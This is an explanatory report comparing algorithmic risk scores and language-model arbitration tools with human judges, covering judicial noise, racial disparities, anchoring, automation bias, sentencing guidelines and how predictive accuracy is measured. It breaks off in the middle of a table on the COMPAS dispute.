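# AI and human judges compared: consistency, bias and over-reliance in sentencing and dispute resolution

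## What it means to trust a machine or a judge with a case

Courts and arbitration bodies use two kinds of artificial intelligence. One is the risk score, which uses a formula and recorded facts such as age and criminal history to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. The other is the language model, which has learned from large amounts of text and can read the papers in a case and write a decision with reasons. Either kind is normally part of a hybrid procedure, in which a human sees the machine's recommendation and makes the final decision.

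Whether algorithms improve justice is disputed. Sunstein (2022) argued in *Governing by Algorithm?* that they can counteract or even remove cognitive biases because they rely on statistics where people use mental shortcuts. He also granted that an algorithm can carry discrimination over from its data. Critics add that a faulty algorithm repeats its error in every case, and that officials who receive its advice may stop thinking for themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), economists who themselves favour well-built algorithms, wrote in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the best one could sometimes say of the algorithms used in American criminal justice was that they were consistent in their mistakes.

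### The decisions and the machines

Legal decisions differ in how much they depend on prediction. Bail is decided first, within a day or two of an arrest. An American judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location monitor, demand money as security, or order detention until trial. The choice should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or endanger the public. A sentence follows a conviction and must take into account the crime, the offender's remorse and society's sense of what the offender deserves, as well as the chance of another offence. Parole boards decide when a prisoner serving, say, four to seven years goes free after the minimum term, and they can also consider conduct in prison. Outside the criminal law, a civil judgment settles a dispute between parties, such as whether a builder broke a contract and how much the client should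 receive. An arbitral award also settles a dispute, but the decision comes from a private arbitrator whom the parties have agreed to accept.

The Public Safety Assessment is a risk score that many American courts use at the bail stage. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the nine factors, covering age, the current charge and the person's record, that are used to predict a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. The score for missing court depends on only four facts, and anyone can calculate it by hand. A charge pending at the time of the arrest, any earlier conviction and a missed hearing more than two years ago each add one point. A single missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. Someone with a pending charge, an old conviction and one recent missed hearing therefore has four points,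 which the organisation's conversion table turns into a 4 on a scale of 1 to 6.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, including how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate, to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The recommendation therefore includes a policy choice as well as the forecasts given by the scores.

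The language model example comes from arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued in writing, without a hearing. Both parties must opt in. They check the system's summary of their submissions, and the system then drafts an award. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, a law firm's guide, describes the technology as structured prompts and conversational AI. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs the award. The system had not yet produced an award as of March 2026, according to another law firm's account, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

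### Three questions about the same machine

People who disagree about trusting such systems are often answering different questions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal risk assessment, separates three: how well the machine predicts alone, how it compares with a judge who has no machine, and what happens to decisions when a judge uses it.

A machine that predicts better than a coin toss can still predict worse than a judge. Even one that predicts better than the judge may not improve decisions, because the judge may ignore its advice or depart from it in the wrong cases. Suppose that over 100 bail hearings a judge alone would err in 25 and a machine in 20, and that both would err in 10 of the same hearings. If the judge sees the machine's advice and chooses between that and her own view, she could make anywhere from 10 errors, if she picks the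 right side of every disagreement, to 35, if she always picks the wrong one. A machine that errs more often than the judge could also help her, provided that its errors fall in other cases and she can tell which.

The answers to these questions differed in a Dane County trial, in which Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly selected the hearings where the judge saw the assessment. They counted it as an error to demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or to release on a signature someone who would not. Showing the judge the assessment made no significant difference to the error rate. A court that always followed the recommendations would have done worse than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime, and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. Yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the validation studies that instruments of this family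 do have predictive power. The Dane County figures are interim and come from one county. They are enough to show that the questions are separate, but not how often the answers differ elsewhere.

### What the judge has that the machine lacks

Part of the reason is that judge and machine work from different information. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model, X stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. U stands for facts about the case that are missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. The symbol ε stands for irrelevant cues that also affect judges, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. The machine's prediction is f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the rules, explicit or not, that each uses to turn information into a forecast.

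A formula like the Public Safety Assessment gives the same score for the same inputs in any courtroom on any day. A judge's decision may shift with her mood, but she can consider information the formula doesn't use. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the algorithm's dataset as longer, because it covers many more past cases, and the judge's as wider, because it holds more about each one. They therefore reject the idea that judges should follow the algorithm as often as possible. A judge has good reason to override the algorithm, meaning to depart from its recommendation, if she learns that the defendant threatened a witness that morning, but not if the defendant's manner irritates her. The court's statistics don't distinguish between these two kinds of override, and the judge may not always know which kind she is making.

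In legal rulings, people even disagree about which facts belong in U and which in ε. A formalist judge, who decides by the stated legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences, treats a claimant's hardship as an irrelevant cue, while another judge might give it weight. Language models also change which facts fall in X and which in U, because they can read a clinical report or a witness statement that a nine-factor score leaves out. But they are somewhat less consistent than the formula, because most choose their words partly at random, so the same papers can produce different drafts.

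### How advice can change the judge

Most of the vocabulary for what can go wrong in a hybrid procedure comes from aviation and medicine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition of automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A judge makes a commission error by detaining a harmless defendant because the score is high. An arbitrator makes an omission error by overlooking a deadline that bars the claim because the machine's draft award left it out. Following correct advice is neither error, so a high rate of agreement between judges and a machine does not prove automation bias. Researchers also need to know which advice was wrong.

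Automation complacency occurs when a reviewer checks a system's output too little because it is usually right. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it becomes evident when someone monitors an automated system less than she should and performance suffers. Earlier experiments found it more likely with highly reliable systems, and both experts and novices show it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a better machine plus a human check will be safe, because fewer errors also give the human less reason to look. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the studies and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for a judge with a crowded list of hearings.

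Skill loss, a decline in a person's own ability after relying on a machine for a task, takes longer and may go unnoticed until the machine fails. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes people who are no longer ready to take over when an automated system returns control to them. An arbitrator who has spent years editing drafts might similarly struggle to write one from scratch. Language models are a particular concern, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, because fluent, coherent advice reduces the effort readers put into working out an alternative.

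### Why a consistent machine can be worse

Much of the argument for machines rests on consistency, which means treating like cases alike, but consistent outcomes can all be wrong. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams at a shooting range. A team whose shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye is biased, and one whose shots scatter widely around it is noisy. In court, bias is error that runs in one direction, on average or against one group, and noise is unwanted variation between decisions in like cases. The same fault can count as either, depending on who is looking. Kahneman said in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021), that a judge who is always harsh has a bias of her own, but that for defendants who may draw her or a lenient colleague, her harshness is part of the court's noise.

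The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error: take the distance between each decision and the right answer, square it, and average the squares. Let t be the right answer, xᵢ one of the decisions and m the average decision. Each error then has two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². When one averages this over all the decisions, the middle term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. That leaves

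mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is m − t and noise is the standard deviation of the decisions.

Suppose five judges sentence the same offender, everyone agrees that 36 months is right, and a machine gives 54 months every time.

| | Sentence (months) | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 12 | −24 | 576 |
| Judge B | 24 | −12 | 144 |
| Judge C | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge D | 48 | +12 | 144 |
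| Judge E | 60 | +24 | 576 |
| Machine | 54 | +18 | 324 |

The five judges' squared errors average 288. Their average sentence is correct, so all of that error is noise, equivalent to about 17 months. The machine has no noise but a bias of 18 months, which gives a squared error of 324, slightly worse than that of the judges, who disagree wildly. If the machine had given 52 months, its squared error would have been 256, lower than the judges' average.

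Squaring the errors is a choice. It makes one error of 24 months count as much as four errors of 12, and it treats a month too many the same as a month too few. Someone who cares most about excessive punishment would instead add up the excess months. If five such offenders each go before a different one of the five judges, some serve a total of 36 months too many and others a total of 36 too few. If the machine sentences all five, they serve a total of 90 months too many. The equation guarantees that less noise means less error as long as bias stays the same, but replacing judges with a machine changes both noise and bias.

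### Which answers anyone can check

The example works only because it assumes everyone agrees that 36 months is the right sentence. In a real case, the right sentence depends on what the offender deserves, on deterrence and on how much weight each should have, and nobody can look it up or learn it from later events. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, reports that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein themselves exclude evaluative judgments from the error equation in their book *Noise*, since error presupposes a true value. The errors in the example depend heavily on that value. If the right sentence were 48 months, the judges' error would be 432 and the machine's only 36, with every sentence in the table unchanged.

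Noise is easier to measure because researchers don't need to know the correct sentence. They can give one case file to many judges and record how much the sentences vary, as studies of sentencing disparities have done. They can also test for bias against a group by changing only the defendant's race in the file and comparing the sentences. Neither method can show whether judges as a whole are too harsh. Legal rulings and damages awards pose the same difficulty.

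Predictions of reoffending can be only partly checked against what happens. Reoffending can be observed only in people whom a court released, a problem known as selective labels. Many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do varies with police resources, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies of missed court dates. Because one person's conduct cannot refute a forecast of 30 percent, testing it requires a large group of people with the same forecast, about 30 in 100 of whom should reoffend if the forecast is accurate.

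Even an excellent forecast is more useful for some decisions than others. At a bail hearing, the judge should mainly weigh whether the defendant is likely to flee or endanger others, although someone still has to decide how much risk justifies detention. At sentencing, the forecast is one consideration among several. An arbitrator deciding whether a builder broke a contract last year may not need a forecast at all.

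## How consistent and impartial human judges are

Noise among judges is most directly visible when many of them sentence the same offender. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) compared the sentences that 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont gave the same offenders by post. Over six weeks, the judges received up to 30 presentence reports, the background documents that probation officers write for the sentencing judge. The first 20 came from real cases of familiar kinds, with names, places and dates changed.

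In one case from the extortion and racketeering category, the sentences ran from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Twelve of the 45 judges whose sentences were counted gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years or less, so a few outliers don't explain the range. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. When the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case were excluded, the remaining judges still disagreed about prison in 12 cases.

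Judges disagreed even though few of them were consistently harsh or lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked 50 judges by severity in each of 13 cases and found only two who were consistently severe and one who was consistently lenient. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the middle, but 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten mildest in another. Judges with more than five years on the federal bench disagreed among themselves about as much as the whole group did, so experience made no clear difference.

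Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give these two sources of disagreement separate names in *Noise*. Level noise is variation in how severe judges are on average. Pattern noise is what remains: one judge is hard on fraud and easy on drugs, and a colleague is the reverse. The two combine in the same way as bias and noise do in the error equation:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein analyzed a 1981 Justice Department survey in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average prison term was 7 years, and sentences for the same offender had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. Some of this variation arose because certain judges were harsher overall, and some because judges differed in which cases they treated more harshly. Each source had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and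 the total is less than their sum because standard deviations combine as squares.

Partridge and Eldridge accepted that judges probably took less care when sentencing on paper, since no real person would go to prison. They thought the effect was small because experienced judges disagreed just as much over familiar offences. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) raised another problem. Parole boards released most prisoners early at the time of Partridge and Eldridge's study, and a later reanalysis attributed much of the apparent disagreement to judges' different assumptions about how long the offender would really serve. Those assumptions could explain much of the gap between 3 and 20 years, but not why judges disagreed about whether to imprison the offender at all.

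### What random assignment adds

Records of real cases avoid the problem of hypothetical sentences, but a judge who gives longer sentences may simply have had worse offenders. Researchers can adjust for the offence and the criminal record, but not for facts that nobody wrote down.

Many courthouses assign cases at random, which makes it possible to compare their judges fairly. If two judges share 600 cases at random, each should receive about the same proportion of armed robbers, first offenders, remorseful defendants and weak prosecutions. Facts missing from the records should balance out too. If the judges' average sentences then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the judges. The comparison works only within one courthouse and one period, since caseloads vary from place to place and year to year.

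Anderson and colleagues express the gap between a harsh judge and a lenient one as

D = (θₕ − θₗ) / E[θ]

where θₕ and θₗ are the two judges' average sentences and E[θ] is the average for the court. If one judge averages 33 months and the other 27, D is 6/30, or 20 percent. They count acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because the lot assigns cases and not convictions. They also correct for chance: two identical judges would still show slightly different averages in any finite set of cases, so the raw gap overstates the real one.

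In another respect, the method understates disagreement. Suppose one judge gives 12 months for every theft and 36 for every drug offence, and her colleague reverses the two sentences. With equal numbers of each offence, both judges average 24 months and D is zero, although they disagree about every defendant. Comparing averages therefore measures level noise but misses most pattern noise.

Federal judges in the same courthouse can still differ widely in the sentences they give. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by the Syracuse University research centre TRAC, compared the median prison sentences, or midpoints, of 873 judges who sentenced about 301,000 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart. The gap was zero in seven courthouses and more than 60 months in five.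 It was wide in some big cities and much narrower in others.

| Courthouse | Judges | Lowest median (months) | Middle judge | Highest median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 23 | 0 | 30 | 64 |
| Manhattan | 33 | 0 | 24 | 45 |
| San Diego | 16 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Miami | 12 | 21 | 27.3 | 37 |

At least half of the people sentenced by Philadelphia's most lenient judge received no prison time. These ranges compare only the two most extreme judges, partly reflect chance, and leave out defendants who were never convicted. TRAC also warns that assignment isn't always random, for instance where semi-retired judges take only certain cases. But chance alone is very unlikely to explain a 64-month gap between judges who sentenced an average of about 200 people each.

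### Asylum cases

Gaps are even wider in asylum cases, where the decision is yes or no and a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent, a difference that nationality and location can't explain.

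*Asylum* (2016), a statistical study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, estimated how much a representative applicant's chance of being granted asylum would vary from judge to judge. The spread was 47 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative and 57 for people who first applied before an immigration judge. GAO could not adjust for the merits of individual claims because the courts' database does not record them.

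TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports similar extremes, with one San Francisco judge granting asylum in 97.1 percent of cases and another in 4.8 percent. Part of this gap may reflect which cases each judge received and when each sat, because the rates cover six years in which grants became much rarer nationally. The Colombian comparison is therefore better evidence that the judge affects the outcome.

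The immigration court has since lost many judges and become stricter. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 immigration judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to 38 percent of the bench at the end of 2024. Unlike other federal judges, immigration judges have no protection against removal by the president, and Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that Trump removed some with high grant rates. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout the six years to 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share of applicants at the end than at the start. By June 2026 the court was refusing 94 percent of applicants. Judges have little room to disagree when the court refuses nearly everyone, so noise may well fall, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether the extra refusals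 are correct.

### Numbers that pull on a sentence

Judges can also give different sentences because they have heard different numbers. Psychologists call this anchoring. People who consider a number before making an estimate tend to give an estimate closer to that number, even when it is irrelevant.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested German legal professionals with written case files. In one experiment, participants imagined a journalist asking whether the sentence in a rape case would be above or below a given figure. Those who heard "one year" gave an average sentence of about 25 months, and those who heard "three years" gave about 33. In a shoplifting case, participants were told that the prosecutor's demand had been picked at random. The average sentence was 4 months when the demand was 3 months, and 6 months when it was 9.

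In the best-known version, participants rolled a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, unaware that the researchers had loaded them to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled a 3 gave the shoplifter an average of 5.3 months, and those who rolled a 9 gave an average of 7.8 months. Experienced professionals were no less susceptible than others.

Trial judges elsewhere respond to numbers in similar ways. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 judges in three countries. The judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years.

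Anchoring has also replicated well outside the law. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and it stays large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking findings. The effect is weak or absent when people happen to see a number without being asked to compare it with their answer. The German participants had to consider the number as a possible sentence, so their results don't imply that a number someone happens to see in a courtroom would change a sentence.

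In a real trial, a judge who moves towards the prosecutor's demand may be giving reasonable weight to the view of someone who knows the case. A number rolled on dice carries no information about the case, so that explanation cannot account for the dice results. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled the legal experiments, and Palo Alto University's summary of their work reports somewhat weaker effects in criminal than in civil cases. A lower counter-demand from the defence slightly reduced the effect of the original number but did not cancel it. If that holds in court, anchoring produces bias as well as noise, because the side that starts the proceedings names its figure first.

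### Racial gaps

Black defendants in the United States receive longer sentences than white defendants on average, but judges are responsible for only part of the difference. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) followed federal cases from arrest to sentence. Black defendants received sentences almost 10 percent longer than white defendants who had similar records and were arrested for the same crimes. Most of that gap arose when prosecutors chose the charges. The odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence, which a judge can do little about, were 1.75 times as high for Black defendants.

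The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) examined sentences imposed after prosecutors had settled the charges. It found that Black men's sentences were 13.4 percent longer than those of similar white men. The gap was 4.7 percent among men who went to prison, so a large part of the difference came from who avoided prison. Both comparisons account only for recorded facts, so the true effect of race could be smaller or larger if Black and white defendants differed in ways that nobody recorded.

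In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) also relied on random assignment. Some New York City judges release almost everyone, and the researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how often Black and white defendants would miss court or be rearrested if all of them went free. When they compared defendants of equal risk, about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained. The result depends on extrapolating from the defendants whom lenient judges released to those whom even these judges detained, but it does not require the researchers to observe everything the judge saw.

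Judges also differ from one another in how they treat race. *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2012) compared judges in Cook County, Illinois, who were randomly assigned felony cases. The gap between the shares of Black and white defendants sent to prison varied more across judges than chance would explain, although the gap in sentence length did not. Random assignment gave the judges comparable caseloads, so differences in their cases can't account for the variation. The method can't identify which judge had the right gap, or whether any did.

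### Hungry judges and hot days

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is often cited in arguments for replacing or assisting judges. It examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole board judges. Prisoners succeeded about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after the judges had eaten. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wore the judges down and that a break restored them.

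That explanation holds only if the order of cases was unrelated to their merits, and it wasn't. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they adjusted for legal representation.

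Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that sensible timekeeping could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings before each break, from 65 percent to almost nothing, even if judges did not tire. Favourable rulings took about 7 minutes and refusals about 5. A judge with six minutes left before lunch may therefore take a case that looks short and leave a longer one until afterwards. Refusals then become more common just before each break, and cases likely to succeed become more common just after it. His simulations did not prove that the judges worked this way, and fatigue may still have some effect, but the drop is not good evidence of it.

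Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, studied 207,000 American immigration cases and reported that a 10°F rise in outdoor temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55 percent. Spamann (2022), in a comment on their article, traced the result to errors in the data and code and to the choice of sample. Correcting the errors cut the estimate by two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the data from four years to three decades, the estimate changed sign, and an effect as large as the original became very unlikely.

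The claims about lunch breaks and the weather still circulate. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) repeats both without mentioning the objections to them. A case against human judges doesn't need either claim. Differences between judges are much better established, because studies over several decades have found them both when judges review identical files and when cases are randomly assigned. Anchoring has also held up in repeated tests, though mostly on hypothetical cases.

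### When severity is a lawful choice

Judges can differ without either being mistaken. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges who detain more people can be choosing between two errors, jailing people who would have behaved well and releasing people who will offend. Suppose two judges make identical risk forecasts for 100 defendants, but one detains the riskiest 20 and the other the riskiest 40. They disagree only about how much risk justifies detention, which the law often leaves partly to them.

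If judges rank the same defendants' risk differently, at least one of them is misjudging it. Research on bail suggests that judges do make such errors, especially with high-risk defendants. Some disagreement also arises because judges depart from the law. In one experiment, judges deciding which state's law governed an accident followed the legally correct rule only 52 percent of the time.

Sentencing is harder to sort in this way, because judges can legitimately disagree about punishment as well as risk. Partridge and Eldridge thought that each of their judges could probably give a rational and consistent explanation of his own sentences. But a court can be inconsistent even if each of its judges is consistent. In the extortion case, whether the offender got 3 years or 20 depended on which judge he happened to be assigned. Even if both sentences were lawful, the difference was noise from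 his point of view.

### What sentencing guidelines changed

The United States tried to reduce these differences with a formula. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984, and the resulting guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge scores the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal history, then finds the matching box in a grid of 258. Each box gives a sentencing range, such as 100 to 125 months, whose top is normally no more than 25 percent above its bottom. Originally, judges could leave the range only if the prosecutor confirmed that the defendant had helped in another case, or if the case had unusual features that the guidelines did not adequately cover.

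Anderson and colleagues compared the same judges before and after the change. In 1986–87, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank proportionally less in months than in percentage terms because sentences had become longer on average.

These figures may overstate the improvement. They compare the sentences judges announced, but under the old system parole boards evened out some of the differences when they set release dates. The 1984 law abolished parole for new federal sentences, so the announced term became much closer to the time served. Congress also introduced many mandatory minimum sentences in the same years, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the guidelines alone.

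Some of the discretion moved to prosecutors. They choose the charge, can agree with the defence on the facts that determine the score, and are the only ones who can ask for a reduction in return for the defendant's help. By the mid-1990s judges were granting that reduction in nearly a fifth of cases. If one prosecutor brings a charge with a ten-year minimum and another accepts five years for the same conduct, the sentences will differ even if the judges are consistent. Anderson and colleagues did not measure disparity caused by prosecutors and acknowledged that the guidelines might have made it worse.

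Sentences also became much harsher, partly because of the minimums and partly because the Act required terms near the legal maximum for repeat offenders. Judges had less room to consider facts that the grid left out, such as a ruined career or lost earnings. In a 1996 survey, 73 percent of federal trial judges thought mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. Stephen Trott, who had urged narrow limits on judges' discretion as a Justice Department official, later wrote as a judge that the solution was worse than the problem it was meant to fix.

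In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Judges must still consult them but may choose another sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) tracked judges in 30 cities, measuring how far each judge's sentencing differed from the city's average. The gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judges averaged 18.2 percentage points in the first years after the ruling and 27.6 in the latest period. Differences between federal districts also grew, according to the Commission's *Inter-District Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices*.

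Whether this growth made sentencing worse depends on whether the guidelines were right. A commentator quoted by Law360 argued that most of the disparity came from judges trying to be more lenient than "indisputably overly severe guidelines". Suppose the guideline sentence is 120 months and three judges, once free to depart from it, give 80, 100 and 120. If the right sentence is 90 months, the average squared error falls from 900 to about 367, even though the judges now disagree. If the right sentence is 120 months, the error rises from zero to about 667.

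## How well risk scores predict reoffending, and for whom

A risk score predicts whether a person will reoffend, using many of the same facts about the offence and criminal record that the federal guidelines use to set a range of sentences. Researchers can compare the prediction with what the person later did.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Designers build a risk score using data on people whose later conduct is known. They record facts, called inputs, about each person and use a statistical method to estimate how strongly each input is associated with reoffending when the others stay the same. That estimate becomes the input's weight. To score a new defendant, an official enters the facts, and software adds up the weights, converts the total to a scale or a percentage, and attaches a label such as "high risk". A local policy may then link the result to a recommendation.

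The Public Safety Assessment's weights apparently come from logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of an outcome. If a fact doubles the odds, for example, it turns a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) into 33 percent (odds of 2 to 4). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the designers rounded the regression results to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

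Officials need detailed rules for the inputs to a risk score. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), published by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, allows only administrative records of a person's adult history, so assessors must ignore anything the defendant tells them in an interview. They count a missed hearing even if the court later dismissed the case. They also count violent convictions charge by charge, so three convictions from one fight put someone in the same top category as convictions for three separate attacks.

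The arithmetic is easy, but APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids assessors to do it by hand, to avoid human error. The software scores the risk of a new arrest and the risk of missing court on the same 1-to-6 scale, but reports the risk of violence only as a yes-or-no flag. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, each local court system writes its own table, the Release Conditions Matrix, to match these results to conditions of release.

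COMPAS, a commercial score, uses far more information. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, its scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells COMPAS and keeps the exact calculation secret. Wisconsin's supreme court nevertheless allowed judges to consult the score at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it also works roughly by adding up weighted facts. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

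The weights of OxRec, a score that Dutch probation officers began using in 2018 to advise courts and prosecutors, are public. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an audit by the Dutch justice inspectorate, describes how it works. The Dutch version has 13 inputs, including age, sex, employment and drug misuse. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to a person's total and being a woman subtracts 1.364. In the standard form of this kind of model, the total becomes a percentage through the formula

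risk = 1 − S^exp(total)

where S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend in the period. Suppose S is 0.8, so that someone with a total of zero has a 20 percent risk. Drug misuse alone raises that to about 29 percent, and being a woman alone lowers it to about 5.5 percent. OxRec's label for violent reoffending is "low" below 10 percent, "medium" from 10 to 30 and "high" above that, so the first two people are medium risk and the woman is low risk.

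These cut-offs are policy choices and vary between tools. OxRec's "high" category for reoffending of any kind starts at 50 percent. On STATIC-99R, which the same probation officers use to score men accused or convicted of sexual offences, "high" starts at 19.6 percent. The officers see the STATIC-99R points and label but not the percentage, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same on both tools.

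Most tools in use around the world are classical statistical models of this sort. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one more advanced machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, which combines many decision trees. The evidence is mixed on whether such methods predict crime better. These methods help most with images, sound or long texts, which contain complicated patterns, whereas criminal justice scores usually draw on only a handful of recorded facts.

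Lawyers disagree about whether these tools count as artificial intelligence. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, use OxRec to examine which systems the European Union's AI Act covers. The Dutch probation service thought that OxRec fell outside the act because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate disagreed because a computer had derived OxRec's weights from data, but it accepted that STATIC-99R is not AI because people devised its rules.

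### What an AUC of 0.7 means

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a risk score. If 5 percent of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts no one will reoffend is right 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

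Suppose three people who reoffended had scores of 8, 6 and 3, and three who did not had scores of 7, 4 and 2. There are nine ways to pair someone from the first group with someone from the second. The person who reoffended has the higher score in six of them, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67.

An AUC of 0.7 means that if one of two defendants will reoffend and the other won't, the tool gives the higher score to the one who will reoffend 7 times in 10. It does not mean that 70 percent of the tool's predictions are correct, or that a defendant with a high score has a 70 percent chance of reoffending. The comparison is artificial, because a judge usually assesses one defendant at a time and doesn't know that exactly one of a pair will reoffend.

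Most tools score around this level or slightly below it. A systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. Fazel and colleagues (2022) reviewed nine sentencing tools and found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. Among studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so some of the extreme results probably came from small samples. An older analysis of 68 studies found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

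The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a tool doubled every forecast, so that 15 percent became 30 and 20 became 40, its AUC would stay the same. Researchers therefore also check calibration, which is whether the forecast percentages match actual reoffending rates.

OxRec's forecasts of reoffending were at first far too high for the Netherlands. Its developers at Oxford derived the weights from 37,100 Swedish prisoners, then tested the score on 15,401 people in the Netherlands before the probation service adopted it. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. The developers scaled down everyone's forecast by the same factor, which corrected the average but could not improve the ranking of people by risk.

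Few validation studies report calibration. This is a serious gap for courts, because a judge deciding whether a 30 percent risk justifies detention needs that figure to be roughly right. A good ranking would be enough only if she had to detain a fixed number of people and wanted to pick the riskiest.

### The dispute over COMPAS

A score that ranks people equally well in two groups can still make different mistakes in each. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

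| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
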